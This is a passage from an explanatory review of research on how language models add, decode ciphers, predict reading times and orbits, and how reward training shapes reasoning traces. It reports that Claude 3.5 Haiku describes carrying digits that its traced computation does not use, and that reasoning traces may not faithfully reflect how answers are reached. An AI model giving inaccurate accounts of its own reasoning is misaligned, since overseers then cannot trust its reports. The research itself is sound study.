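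The tests mostly supported this account. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku output 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should then have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. Haiku output 91 instead, so the trace is evidently missing something.

Ameisen and colleagues also explain why the model needs a separate step that looks up pairs of digits. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose one feature tried to detect every pair of numbers that sums to 5. Let $f(m,n)$ be its total for $m+n$. Since each number makes its own contribution to the total,

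$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one term on the right must also be positive. The feature would then also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which do not sum to 5. Therefore, no feature can compute a sum directly from two numbers, and the model needs an intermediate step whatever its training data. This limit comes from how the units and features are built, not from how people add.

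The same last-digit feature is also active in text that contains no arithmetic question. In one example, Haiku had to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Haiku has therefore learned something more general than a list of answers to sums, though not the procedure taught in school.

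### Why Claude's explanation does not match

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it got 95. It replied that it added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, so Haiku had not switched to carrying.

They argue that Haiku learned to explain addition and to do addition through different processes. It learned to explain by imitating people's descriptions of carrying in its training data, and to calculate because training adjusted its weights until they produced correct sums. Neither process trains the model to make its explanations match its calculations. A model can therefore describe a human strategy fluently without using it, so asking models how they solve problems is a poor way to find out.

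The trace shows this for one sum in one model, and the comparison is between Haiku and the written method people learn. Someone adding 36 and 59 mentally might well start from a rough total, and Ameisen and colleagues invite readers to try the sum in their heads and compare.

### Helices and heuristics

Other researchers have studied openly available models and reached conclusions that at first seem incompatible. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked at GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which came out between 2021 and 2024. They found that these models represent each number $a$ up to 99 approximately by its place on a line and on four circles:

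$$\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right] \quad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

A line combined with one circle makes a helix, like a coiled spring, and they call the full combination a generalised helix. The circle with $T = 10$ returns to its starting point every ten numbers, so 36 and 46 share a position on it. Each circle holds part of the information about a number, and one can add on each circle separately:

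| Circle | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum, 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T = 2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $T = 5$ | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| $T = 10$ | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| $T = 100$ | 36 | 59 | 95 |

To test whether the models use these shapes, Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching, but inserted the helix for a different first number instead of stored activity. They then measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. In GPT-J, the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's real activity and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. In GPT-J's middle layers, attention copies the helices for the two numbers to the end of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

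Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate how layers 14 to 18 turn two helices into one. Clock and Pizza differ in this step, so the evidence for circles is much stronger than the evidence for Clock. They acknowledge that Clock may be only one of several methods a model uses together.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models and concluded that the models use no single algorithm for arithmetic. The researchers argue that each model instead has a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each contribute to the right answer. For example, one unit in Llama 3 8B is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of those numbers. For 226 − 68, it raises the score of 158 but also those of nearby numbers, and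 units with different rules narrow down the answer.

About 200 units (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough for most of Llama 3 8B's arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these units to a rule such as "the first number is even" or "the answer is in this range". When they switched off all the units for one rule at a time, accuracy on the problems that rule covers fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The drop was partial because several rules support each answer. Pythia's published training checkpoints show that the rules accumulated gradually and already produced most of the model's correct answers early in training.

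The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. One describes how a model represents numbers, and the other describes what individual units do with that representation. A unit that responds to even numbers can use the circle with $T = 2$, and one that responds to a range of answers can use the line or the circle with $T = 100$. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled GPT-J's most important units as waves with the same four periods, and these waves preserved about 75% of the real units' performance.

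The Anthropic trace also fits both accounts. On the circle with $T = 10$, neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart and easy to distinguish, which suits the last-digit path. On the circle with $T = 100$, they are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise leaves a rough estimate. Ameisen and colleagues say their results broadly agree with the heuristics account and describe the helix work as complementary. They also found features that waves describe badly, such as one for numbers that begin with 95. Nikankin and colleagues also regard the circles as only part of the mechanism.

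The remaining disagreement is whether this amounts to an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues argue that a real algorithm would work on every problem, and these models make mistakes. GPT-J, for example, gets about a fifth of two-digit additions wrong. But a noisy version of the Clock algorithm would make mistakes too, so a better test would be whether the later layers depend on one shared representation of the sum, as Kantamneni and Tegmark's results suggest, or whether many units each act directly on the answer.

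### Evidence of carrying

Some evidence suggests that trained networks add numbers in human-like steps. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained probes on Llama 3 8B Instruct while it added three-digit numbers. By layer 19 of 32, the probes could detect with almost perfect accuracy whether the ones, tens or hundreds column produced a carry. But the sum also became readable by layer 19, so the information about carrying might be a by-product of finding the answer rather than a step towards it.

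A transformer can learn to carry, though. Yan cites a 2024 study by Kruthoff in which a network with only two layers learned to add each column and pass on the carry. So the architecture doesn't rule out the school procedure, and large language models that add by other means must do so for some other reason. Yan also cites tests in which models that were good at ordinary addition did badly when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits, or gave different answers to A + B and B + A, which should not happen in a system that had fully learned the school procedure.

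### The limits of tracing circuits

Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition is an unusually clear case. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Even for these, the diagrams leave out most of what the model does, and researchers decide which features to group together and what to call them.

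The second network is also an imperfect copy. The largest one trained on Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22%, which appears in the traces as unexplained error. When researchers changed a feature, the effects in the copy and the original were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. The method also holds attention fixed, so it can trace information between positions but can't explain why the model moved it. It would miss a step like the multiplication that attention performed in the small Clock networks.

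Another problem affects circuits found by any of the usual methods. Researchers normally collect many examples of a task, find the parts of the model that matter on average, and check that those parts alone reproduce the model's behaviour. A score of 1 means they reproduce it fully and 0 means they do no better than a model with every part disabled. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show that a circuit can pass this check while combining several mechanisms. They mixed addition problems with an unrelated task, remembering which object is in which box, and searched Llama 3.1 8B for a single circuit:

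| Circuit found using | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both tasks mixed | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit looked as good as the separate ones, but nearly all its connections came from one or both of them. Nikankin and colleagues' arithmetic circuit scored 0.96 on a similar check, but this does not show that the model handles all arithmetic in one way. Within addition, Rai and colleagues found only mild signs that a model uses more than one method. They compared five pairs of addition datasets that differed in wording, difficulty or setting. In three pairs, each dataset's circuit also worked on the other dataset, while in the other two pairs only one of the circuits did.

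The models studied are also old. Rai and colleagues' 2026 paper examined GPT-2 Small, from 2019, and two models from 2024. The other circuits described here come from models released between 2021 and 2024. Kantamneni and Tegmark caution that newer or larger models may add differently.

How developers split numbers into tokens could strongly affect which method of addition a model learns. Llama 3 models receive any number of up to three digits as a single token, so 226 is one token, whereas the school procedure works on 2, 2 and 6 separately. Some models, such as Google's Gemma 2 9B, do receive digits one at a time, and Nikankin and colleagues point out that such models might use a different mechanism. A controlled comparison would train the same model twice on the same text, once with multi-digit tokens and once with single-digit tokens, and look for carrying in both.

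## What next-word prediction does to language models

Language models learn to add, translate and write code mostly by practising one task, which is to predict the next word of a text. (Strictly, they predict the next token.) For a text of $N$ tokens $z_1, \dots, z_N$, training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \log p_\theta(z_{i+1} \mid z_1, \dots, z_i)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the token that came next. Suppose a model reads "I wrote a" and gives "letter" a probability of 0.5, "book" 0.3 and "waffle" 0.001. If the next word is "letter", the loss for that word is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. It would be 1.20 for "book" and 6.91 for "waffle".

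Like a network that predicts people's choices, a language model scores best when it gives each possible next word a probability equal to how often that word follows the preceding text. Internet text also contains examples of many other tasks, such as "17 + 34 =" followed by the answer, so a model that gets better at prediction also learns some arithmetic.

### Working out a model's weak points from its training

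Language models are trained to predict the next word, so asking one to decode a cipher uses it for something other than its training task. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that researchers can predict where a model will fail by analysing the problem it was trained to solve, much as rational analysis does for people. They compare this to explaining an animal's abilities by how it lives. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, hide thousands of seeds a year and do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend less on hidden food.

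The main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13, called rot-13, turns "Stay here!" into "Fgnl urer!". People use rot-13 online to hide puzzle hints and spoilers. Rot-12 is no more complicated but more than 100 times rarer in Internet text. Each coded message has one right answer, and moving the letters back works for any shift and any message, so neither the cipher's popularity nor the message's content should matter.

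McCoy and colleagues expected both to matter to a language model. Its task is to find the most probable output given the input, and by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\, P(\text{output})$$

For a cipher, the first factor on the right should determine the answer, because it is zero for every output except the correct one. But a network's estimates are imprecise, so several outputs remain possible, and $P(\text{output})$, the probability of the sentence as ordinary text, influences which one the network produces.

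In one test, the correct answer said that names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed". Suppose that, from the letters alone, GPT-4 favoured "chanted" by 20 to 1, but the sentence with "changed" was 100 times as probable as text. Multiplying the two gives odds of 5 to 1 for "changed". McCoy and colleagues argue at Marr's computational level, so they do not claim that the model stores two such numbers and multiplies them. They would expect similar behaviour from any system that models the probabilities of text.

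They made three predictions. Models should do better when the answer is probable text, when the task is common in the training data and, less reliably, when the input is probable text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, tested these on five models and eleven tasks. They took probable sentences from a news site, then made improbable ones by swapping in unlikely words and shuffling the order. GPT-4 gave these results:

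| Task | Easier condition | Accuracy | Harder condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Probable answer | 51% | Improbable answer | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Probable answer | 97% | Improbable answer | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Probable answer | 83% | Improbable answer | 2% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Most common variant | 42% | Rare variant | 23% |
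| Encode in rot-13 | Probable input | 21% | Improbable input | 11% |

These figures are dated because they come from a June 2023 version of GPT-4 that answered without writing out any steps. Prompting it to work through the ciphers step by step raised its accuracy substantially, but it still did better on common shifts and probable answers.

GPT-4 was tested on all 25 possible shifts. It decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common online, and under 3% with any other shift. On rare shifts it often produced famous text instead, such as "To be or not to be". Claude 3 could decode some rare shifts, so it had apparently learned a more general procedure, but it was still most accurate with a shift of 13.

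Rot-13 has another advantage besides its popularity. The alphabet has 26 letters, so moving 13 places forward or back gives the same result, and a model that gets the direction wrong still succeeds. This cannot explain the high scores for shifts of 1 and 3, but it shows why counting examples in existing text is an imperfect test. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) controlled frequency directly by mixing examples of two tasks, one of them modular addition, into the training text of models with between 4 million and 4 billion weights. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. How often a task appears therefore affects whether a model learns it, but a larger model needs fewer examples.

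McCoy and colleagues expect people to depend less on probability than language models do, because people can apply the same explicit procedure to any shift, but they did not test people. People also find probable sentences easier to process, and someone reading bad handwriting might mistake "chanted" for "changed". The failures on rare shifts are better evidence that the models' strategy differs from a human one, since a person who has learned to decode rot-13 by counting letters should also manage rot-12.

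### Does training for reasoning remove the effect?

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, a reasoning model released in preview in September 2024. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave o1 many of the same tests. It did far better than the earlier models on rare tasks and scored about the same on the common and rare versions of all five tasks they compared. But its accuracy at decoding ciphers still depended on how probable the answer was, rising from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

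Scores near 100% can hide a difference in difficulty, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When o1 had to sort words that all began with "i", it did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded rot-13 better than rot-12 when the answers were less probable sentences. The rare version of a task sometimes took more reasoning tokens even when accuracy was nearly the same. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9% accuracy, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. On three of the five tasks, however, the common and rare versions took about the same number of tokens.

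Tests from 2025 found related problems in other models. In *CipherBank* (2025), models often decoded part of a message and guessed the rest from its meaning, sometimes writing a synonym of the correct word. When the researchers added noise to the 40 most predictable messages, Claude 3.5's score fell from 59.2 to 25.1 and that of o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, from 24.3 to 5.8. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that models, including GPT-4o, performed differently with a shift of 3 than with other shifts, and attributes this to the number of shift-3 ciphers online. A prompting method in *Strategy-Induct* (2026) helped most on the less common shifts, possibly because its prompts told models what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet.

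Newer models have replaced all of these, so the results do not show how much of the effect remains in the best models of late 2026. High accuracy in those models would not tell us either, as o1's acronym results show. A good test would need harder items or a count of reasoning tokens.

### Better predictors, worse models of readers

People also predict upcoming words when they read. They spend less time on predictable words, and their brains respond less strongly to them. Researchers therefore use language models to estimate how predictable each word is. The measure is surprisal, $-\log p(\text{word} \mid \text{context})$, the same quantity that training reduces.

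To test a language model, researchers record how long people spend on each word, either by tracking their eyes or by having them press a key to reveal the next word. They fit a statistical model that predicts these times from basic properties of the words, then add the language model's surprisal for each word and measure how much the fit improves. Before language models, researchers had to estimate word probabilities by asking people to complete sentences. That method would take enormous samples to distinguish the probabilities of two unlikely words, such as "banana" and "cassowary" after "I purchased a".

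Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also fitted human reading times better. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) describes how this relationship then reversed. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported in 2023 that larger transformers fitted reading times less well, and that the fit was best after about two billion tokens of training. Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion. Oh and Linzen argue that current models predict words that ordinary readers cannot.

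A language model can have facts in its long-term memory that a reader lacks, so it can underestimate how much a word will surprise them. If a model gives "Tupelo" a probability of 0.9 in the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo", its surprisal is 0.11, which implies that readers should hardly pause. For a reader who has no idea and would give it 0.01, the surprisal is 4.61. Models underestimate human surprise most for names like this, and the mismatch is greater in larger models. In another study, training on some biology and physics text helped models predict the reading times of experts in those fields, but training on too much of it made the predictions worse.

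A transformer can look back at every earlier word in its context, whereas words fade from a person's short-term memory. When a passage repeats, models give the repeated words probabilities close to 1, while people predict them less accurately and their reading speeds up less than it would with perfect memory. People also struggle with "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt" because they lose track of which animal did what, and models underpredict this difficulty at the main verb.

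The evidence for these explanations is mostly indirect, since few reading studies have varied what readers know or how much they must remember. Some experiments have instead limited models' memory, and several found that models fit reading data better when they gave more weight to recent words or had access to only the last few. However, Thamma and Heilbron reported in 2025 that fading memory helped models learn language but made their predictions of reading times worse.

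A poor fit might also mean that reading times depend on more than prediction. In "The old man the boat", "man" is the verb, and readers slow down much more than surprisal predicts. Oh and Linzen suggest this may be because a transformer can represent several readings of a sentence at once. Readers might instead spend some of the extra time working out the sentence's structure again, which surprisal would not capture even if the model predicted exactly as people do.

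Oh and Linzen propose giving models more humanlike limits. Developers could train them on a human-sized amount of text, or return to recurrent networks, which have to compress earlier text. They could also change the training objective to reward predicting words similar in meaning to the correct one, which might produce broader predictions. The usual loss does not reward predicting a different city in place of Tupelo, whereas people often predict a word's general meaning without predicting the word itself.

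A simpler method flattens the probabilities after training. For instance, taking the square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.75 and 0.25. Such adjustments have improved the fit to human data, but they change only the output and do not make the model's way of predicting any more human.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and give answers people prefer, does not reliably improve the fit to human reading times either. Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues reported in 2024 that instruction-tuned models often fitted reading times worse than the same models before tuning. Although people choose the preferred answers, the training rewards a model for good replies, not for matching what a reader expects to come next in a text.

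These results fit Griffiths's argument that human strategies depend on human limits. They count against the idea, a simple extension of the Platonic hypothesis, that better models should become more like people. However, reading times test a model's output probabilities, while the Platonic hypothesis is about internal representations, so larger models could still match brain activity better than smaller ones.

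### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of the planets by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitational force, which also applied to many other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained only to predict orbits would learn that law.

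Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They turned these positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins, then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next token. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999.

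To find out what the transformer had learned, the researchers used an "inductive bias probe". Unlike the probes described earlier, it involves training the network on a small new task and examining how it generalises. A simpler experiment in the same paper illustrates the method. An agent starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and can move left, move right or stay. The sequences "right, right, left, right" and "right, stay, right" both end at position 3. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network further on 100 labelled sequences. If the network keeps track of position, it should give the same label to any two sequences that end in the same place. Repeating this with different random labels shows whether it also distinguishes between positions.

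For orbits, the equivalent of the agent's position is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine the motion in Newton's theory. Vafa and colleagues trained the transformer further on 100 small tasks whose answers depended only on these quantities. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

They also trained it to output gravitational force directly. After seeing the true forces at 1% of the points on our own solar system's orbits, it predicted the rest poorly. Then they trained it on force magnitudes in thousands of other systems and searched for a formula that described its answers. The true law is

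$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not even depend on distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

That comparison favours the simple method, because a small planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so its positions alone are not enough to work out how strong the force on it is. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by giving the transformer two true forces from each test orbit. Missing masses also cannot explain the transformer's errors on our own solar system, because the researchers had rescaled the forces in each orbit there so that mass no longer mattered.

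Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest why a network that predicts well can still have such gaps. Networks trained on sequences of moves almost always chose a legal next move. When the researchers trained them further to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed boards often contained mistakes but still allowed the same legal moves as the real boards. The original training had rewarded the networks for tracking the board only as far as they needed to predict the next move.

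Prediction still taught the networks a good deal about the board. A transformer first trained to predict moves could learn to identify which colour had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. A network can therefore learn something useful for new tasks without representing the whole state that a person would use to describe the game.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three general reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions in five simulated orbits and ten force values for each. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining points were poor. But the prompt did not say the values were forces, so the test measured whether the models would recognise the law unprompted, not whether they knew it.

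### Is prediction to blame?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) reply that the transformer failed because of how it received the data. Once positions become tokens, the network has to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins are close together in space. In Vafa and colleagues' trained model, the best linear readout of a coordinate from its token had an $R^2$ of only 0.86. Without an accurate map of positions, the model could hardly calculate distances or forces.

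Liu and colleagues trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to the inputs so that the models learned to cope with their own errors. They then varied how many past positions each model could see:

| Past positions visible | Force readable from activity ($R^2$) | Shape of the ellipse readable ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |

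They conclude that a long context produces a Keplerian model, which fits an ellipse to the past, while a short one produces a Newtonian model, which works out forces. A little algebra shows why two positions might push a model towards forces. Over a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

where $r_t$ is the current position and $a_t$ the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. To predict the curve of the orbit from only two positions, a model has to take account of the acceleration. With 100 positions, it can extend the curve instead, and Liu and colleagues found that this gave more accurate predictions.

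Liu and colleagues also used an easier task. Every orbit had a sun of the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the sun's mass varied, and two positions would not be enough to work it out. Liu and colleagues also relied on linear probes, which cannot show that the network would use force on a new task.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the tokens and the next-token objective but also trained the model to report each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Averaged over five training runs, the error in predicted positions fell from 0.86 to 0.14 (in squared Earth–Sun distances), although the model did not use the extra output when predicting. A similar objective based on a quantity that is not constant gave an average error of 2.02, but the angular-momentum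 version had the lower error in only three of the five runs.

Learning forces was harder. In a separate experiment, Christou and colleagues gave the model positions relative to the star and trained it to predict how its own internal activity would change as each planet moved. They then trained it further on a few true forces. The average agreement between predicted and true force directions was 0.54, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.34 for the plain model. That result comes from a single pretraining run.

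A model trained on next-step prediction can therefore learn forces, but it does not need to when extending the curve predicts just as well. Liu and colleagues obtained the more Newtonian model by removing most of its memory, which made it somewhat less accurate. Oh and Linzen recommend a similar tradeoff for models of human readers.

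## What rewarding correct answers does to reasoning models

Next-word prediction scores a language model on how closely it matches existing text. To make a reasoning model, developers usually add a stage called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model's final answer is right. The program does not check the reasoning trace, the text the model writes before it answers. Even so, several studies have found that reasoning models write longer traces for problems that take people longer. Researchers disagree about whether the reward causes this match and whether the match is evidence about strategy.

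### How the training works

Suppose a model has to work out 17 × 24, and the training program has the answer, 408, on file. One round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ.
2. A checker compares each final answer with 408 and gives the attempt a reward $r$ of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
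3. The program calculates how much better or worse each attempt did than the group.
4. It adjusts the weights so that every token in the better attempts becomes more probable and every token in the worse ones less probable.

In a widely used version called GRPO, attempt $i$ gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two of eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the rewards do not differ and the model learns nothing from that problem.

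One attempt at 17 × 24 might multiply 17 by 20 and by 4 and add the results. Another might add up twenty-four 17s, and a third might make two mistakes that cancel out. All three end in 408 and get the same score. Over thousands of problems, the reward still favors methods that produce more right answers, but it doesn't otherwise distinguish between methods. Similarly, AlphaZero's training on the results of its own chess games didn't prescribe which moves it should make.

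This reward does nothing to make the trace an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. In New York University's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Pavel Izmailov, a professor there who also works with Anthropic's reasoning team, said "the chances are not very high" that current training encourages faithful traces.

Developers rarely rely on rewarding correct answers alone. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, also trained its reasoning model R1 on written-out solutions before and between rounds of reward training, so some of R1's habits may come from imitating those solutions.

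### Response times and trace lengths

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) gave people and reasoning models the same seven types of problem. These were sums in numerals, sums in words, syllogisms, checks of logical consistency, relational problems (if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, who is tallest?), intuitive judgments about causes, and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid. The researchers timed the people but counted tokens for the models, because a computer's processing time depends mostly on its hardware.

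*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the correlation between R1's trace length and human response time averaged 0.57 within each type of problem. When the averages for the seven types were compared, the correlation was 0.97. Arithmetic took the least effort from both people and models, and ARC took the most, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. Evelina Fedorenko, who led the research, called the convergence striking because the people who build these models "don't care if they do it like humans".

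The correlation of 0.97 is based on only seven points, and almost any solver would work longer on an ARC puzzle than on an arithmetic problem. The correlation within problem types is better evidence of a specific match, but at 0.57 it accounts for about a third of the variation in human times.

The match also appears in judgments with no checkable answer. In *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, Davidson (2025) showed pairs of invented social media posts to 1,854 people and asked which post was more likely to break a platform's rules. People took about 4.5 seconds longer to choose when both posts used the same slur or neither used one. Three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) also used many more tokens on those pairs. Davidson did not test models without reasoning training, so the study cannot show whether that training produced the pattern.

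### Objections and replies

In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) argued that if trace length reflects the work a problem needs, changing the length should change how well the model does. They varied the length in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, by using its low, medium and high reasoning-effort settings and by removing the trace altogether. Accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks. The model's traces were also about as long for one-digit sums as for two-digit sums, although people took longer on the two-digit ones. Vankov and colleagues suggest that the training data pairs harder problems with longer worked solutions, and that reasoning models may just reproduce that pattern.

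Removing the trace tests this more directly than changing the setting does. If a model does just as well without a trace, it did not need one for those problems, so the number of tokens cannot measure work it had to do. This applies only to problems the model can solve without writing out steps.

Two other critics questioned the inference from behaviour to mechanism. Yueqing Hu argued that a trace may be scaffolding, text that helps the model produce its next words without recording how it finds the answer. Dujmović compared a bird with a car to argue that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism.

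De Varda and colleagues replied to all three. According to Hu and Wang, De Varda's group defended the match as a solid finding about what makes problems demanding, but did not claim that it establishes a shared algorithm. They also argued that traces, like people's spoken accounts of their own thinking, can be informative without being transparent records of the computation. So even on their reading, the correlation leaves open whether people and models use the same strategy.

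### Changing the effort setting

Hu and Wang tested whether the effort setting changes how well the models match human times. They ran GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B at all three settings on every task except ARC, which they left out because it depends on vision. Correlations with human times ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 across tasks and models, and hardly changed with the setting. Hu and Wang conclude that training had already fixed how the models divide their tokens among problems.

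The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the setting hardly changed the traces either. On arithmetic, the models wrote about as many tokens at the high setting as at the low one. Hu and Wang acknowledge in their methods that a stable correlation means little if the setting has no real effect on length, and their statistical tests were inconclusive. Their result also makes Vankov and colleagues' comparison of the three settings less informative, but it doesn't weaken the test without any trace.

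The detailed arithmetic results provide better evidence that trace length follows difficulty. Hu and Wang compared easier and harder problems in four ways: addition versus subtraction, two numbers versus three, one-digit versus two-digit numbers, and no carrying versus carrying. The models wrote more for the harder kind in 47 of 48 comparisons. Since the three settings produced nearly the same traces, these amount to roughly 16 separate comparisons, but the pattern is still consistent. It also differs from Vankov and colleagues' result for one-digit and two-digit sums, which came from only 12 problems.

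Carrying reliably slowed people when the sums were in numerals but not when they were in words. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same difference, but the smaller model did not show it reliably. Padding every answer by a fixed amount would not produce this pattern. However, the pattern does not show that GPT-OSS-120B carries digits internally, because a written description of carrying gets longer when there is something to carry, and a model can write one without adding that way. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying when it had added by another method.

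### Copying another model's reasoning

If the reward matters, a model trained only to copy a reward-trained model's text might not show the same match with people. This copying, called distillation, is common because it is a cheap way to make small reasoning models. A student model trains on a teacher's outputs, here R1's traces and answers. The student's objective is again next-word prediction, so it scores well by writing what R1 wrote.

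In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (January 2026), Hu, Peng and colleagues compared 14 models on the same six tasks. The models were R1, its non-reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-V3, six students that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and an instruction-tuned "base" model to match each student. They prompted the base models to think step by step and counted everything those models wrote.

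| Models | Average accuracy | Average correlation with human times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.2% | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.56 |
| Six distilled students | 90.0% | 0.34 |
| Six base models | 85.7% | 0.53 |

The students solved more problems than the base models, but their trace lengths matched human times less well. They had learned to write about as much as R1 overall without learning which problems R1 wrote more about. The pattern of long and short traces in the students correlated with R1's at only 0.32, slightly lower than the 0.39 for the base models. (The Chinese title refers to a man who tried to copy the elegant walk of the people of Handan and forgot his own.)

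Hu and colleagues attribute the loss in correlation to a fixed multiplier. They found that the students used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as the base models, whatever the task. But a fixed multiplier cannot explain the lower correlation. If a base model writes 100, 200 and 400 tokens for three problems and its student writes 244, 488 and 976, both sets of lengths correlate equally well with human times. The students must also have changed how they divided tokens among individual problems.

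Another explanation they offer is that imitation gives every token equal weight, including filler, while reward training reinforces text that helped reach a right answer. In GRPO, however, every token in an attempt also gets the same score, so the difference appears only over many attempts. Filler turns up in both successes and failures, so its effects tend to cancel, while useful steps turn up more often in successes.

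It is also uncertain whether distillation destroyed a match the students once had, because the study's base models were instruction-tuned and some students started from other versions. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) lists the starting point of one of these students as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, not the instruction-tuned model that Hu and colleagues tested. The comparison does show that imitating R1 left the students with a weaker match than that of similar models not trained on R1's traces.

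### How much the reward can explain

Without R1's training, the base models reached a correlation of 0.53, about five-sixths of R1's, by writing out steps when asked. This limits how much of R1's correlation can be attributed to the reward. Harder problems often take more steps to write out, which could produce much of the correlation in any competent model. Hu and colleagues also did not adjust their correlations for problem length, which can affect both measures.

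The base models are much smaller than R1, so the closest comparison is with DeepSeek-V3, where the gap was only 0.08. Some instruction-tuned models were also trained with rewards, so either gap could understate the reward's effect.

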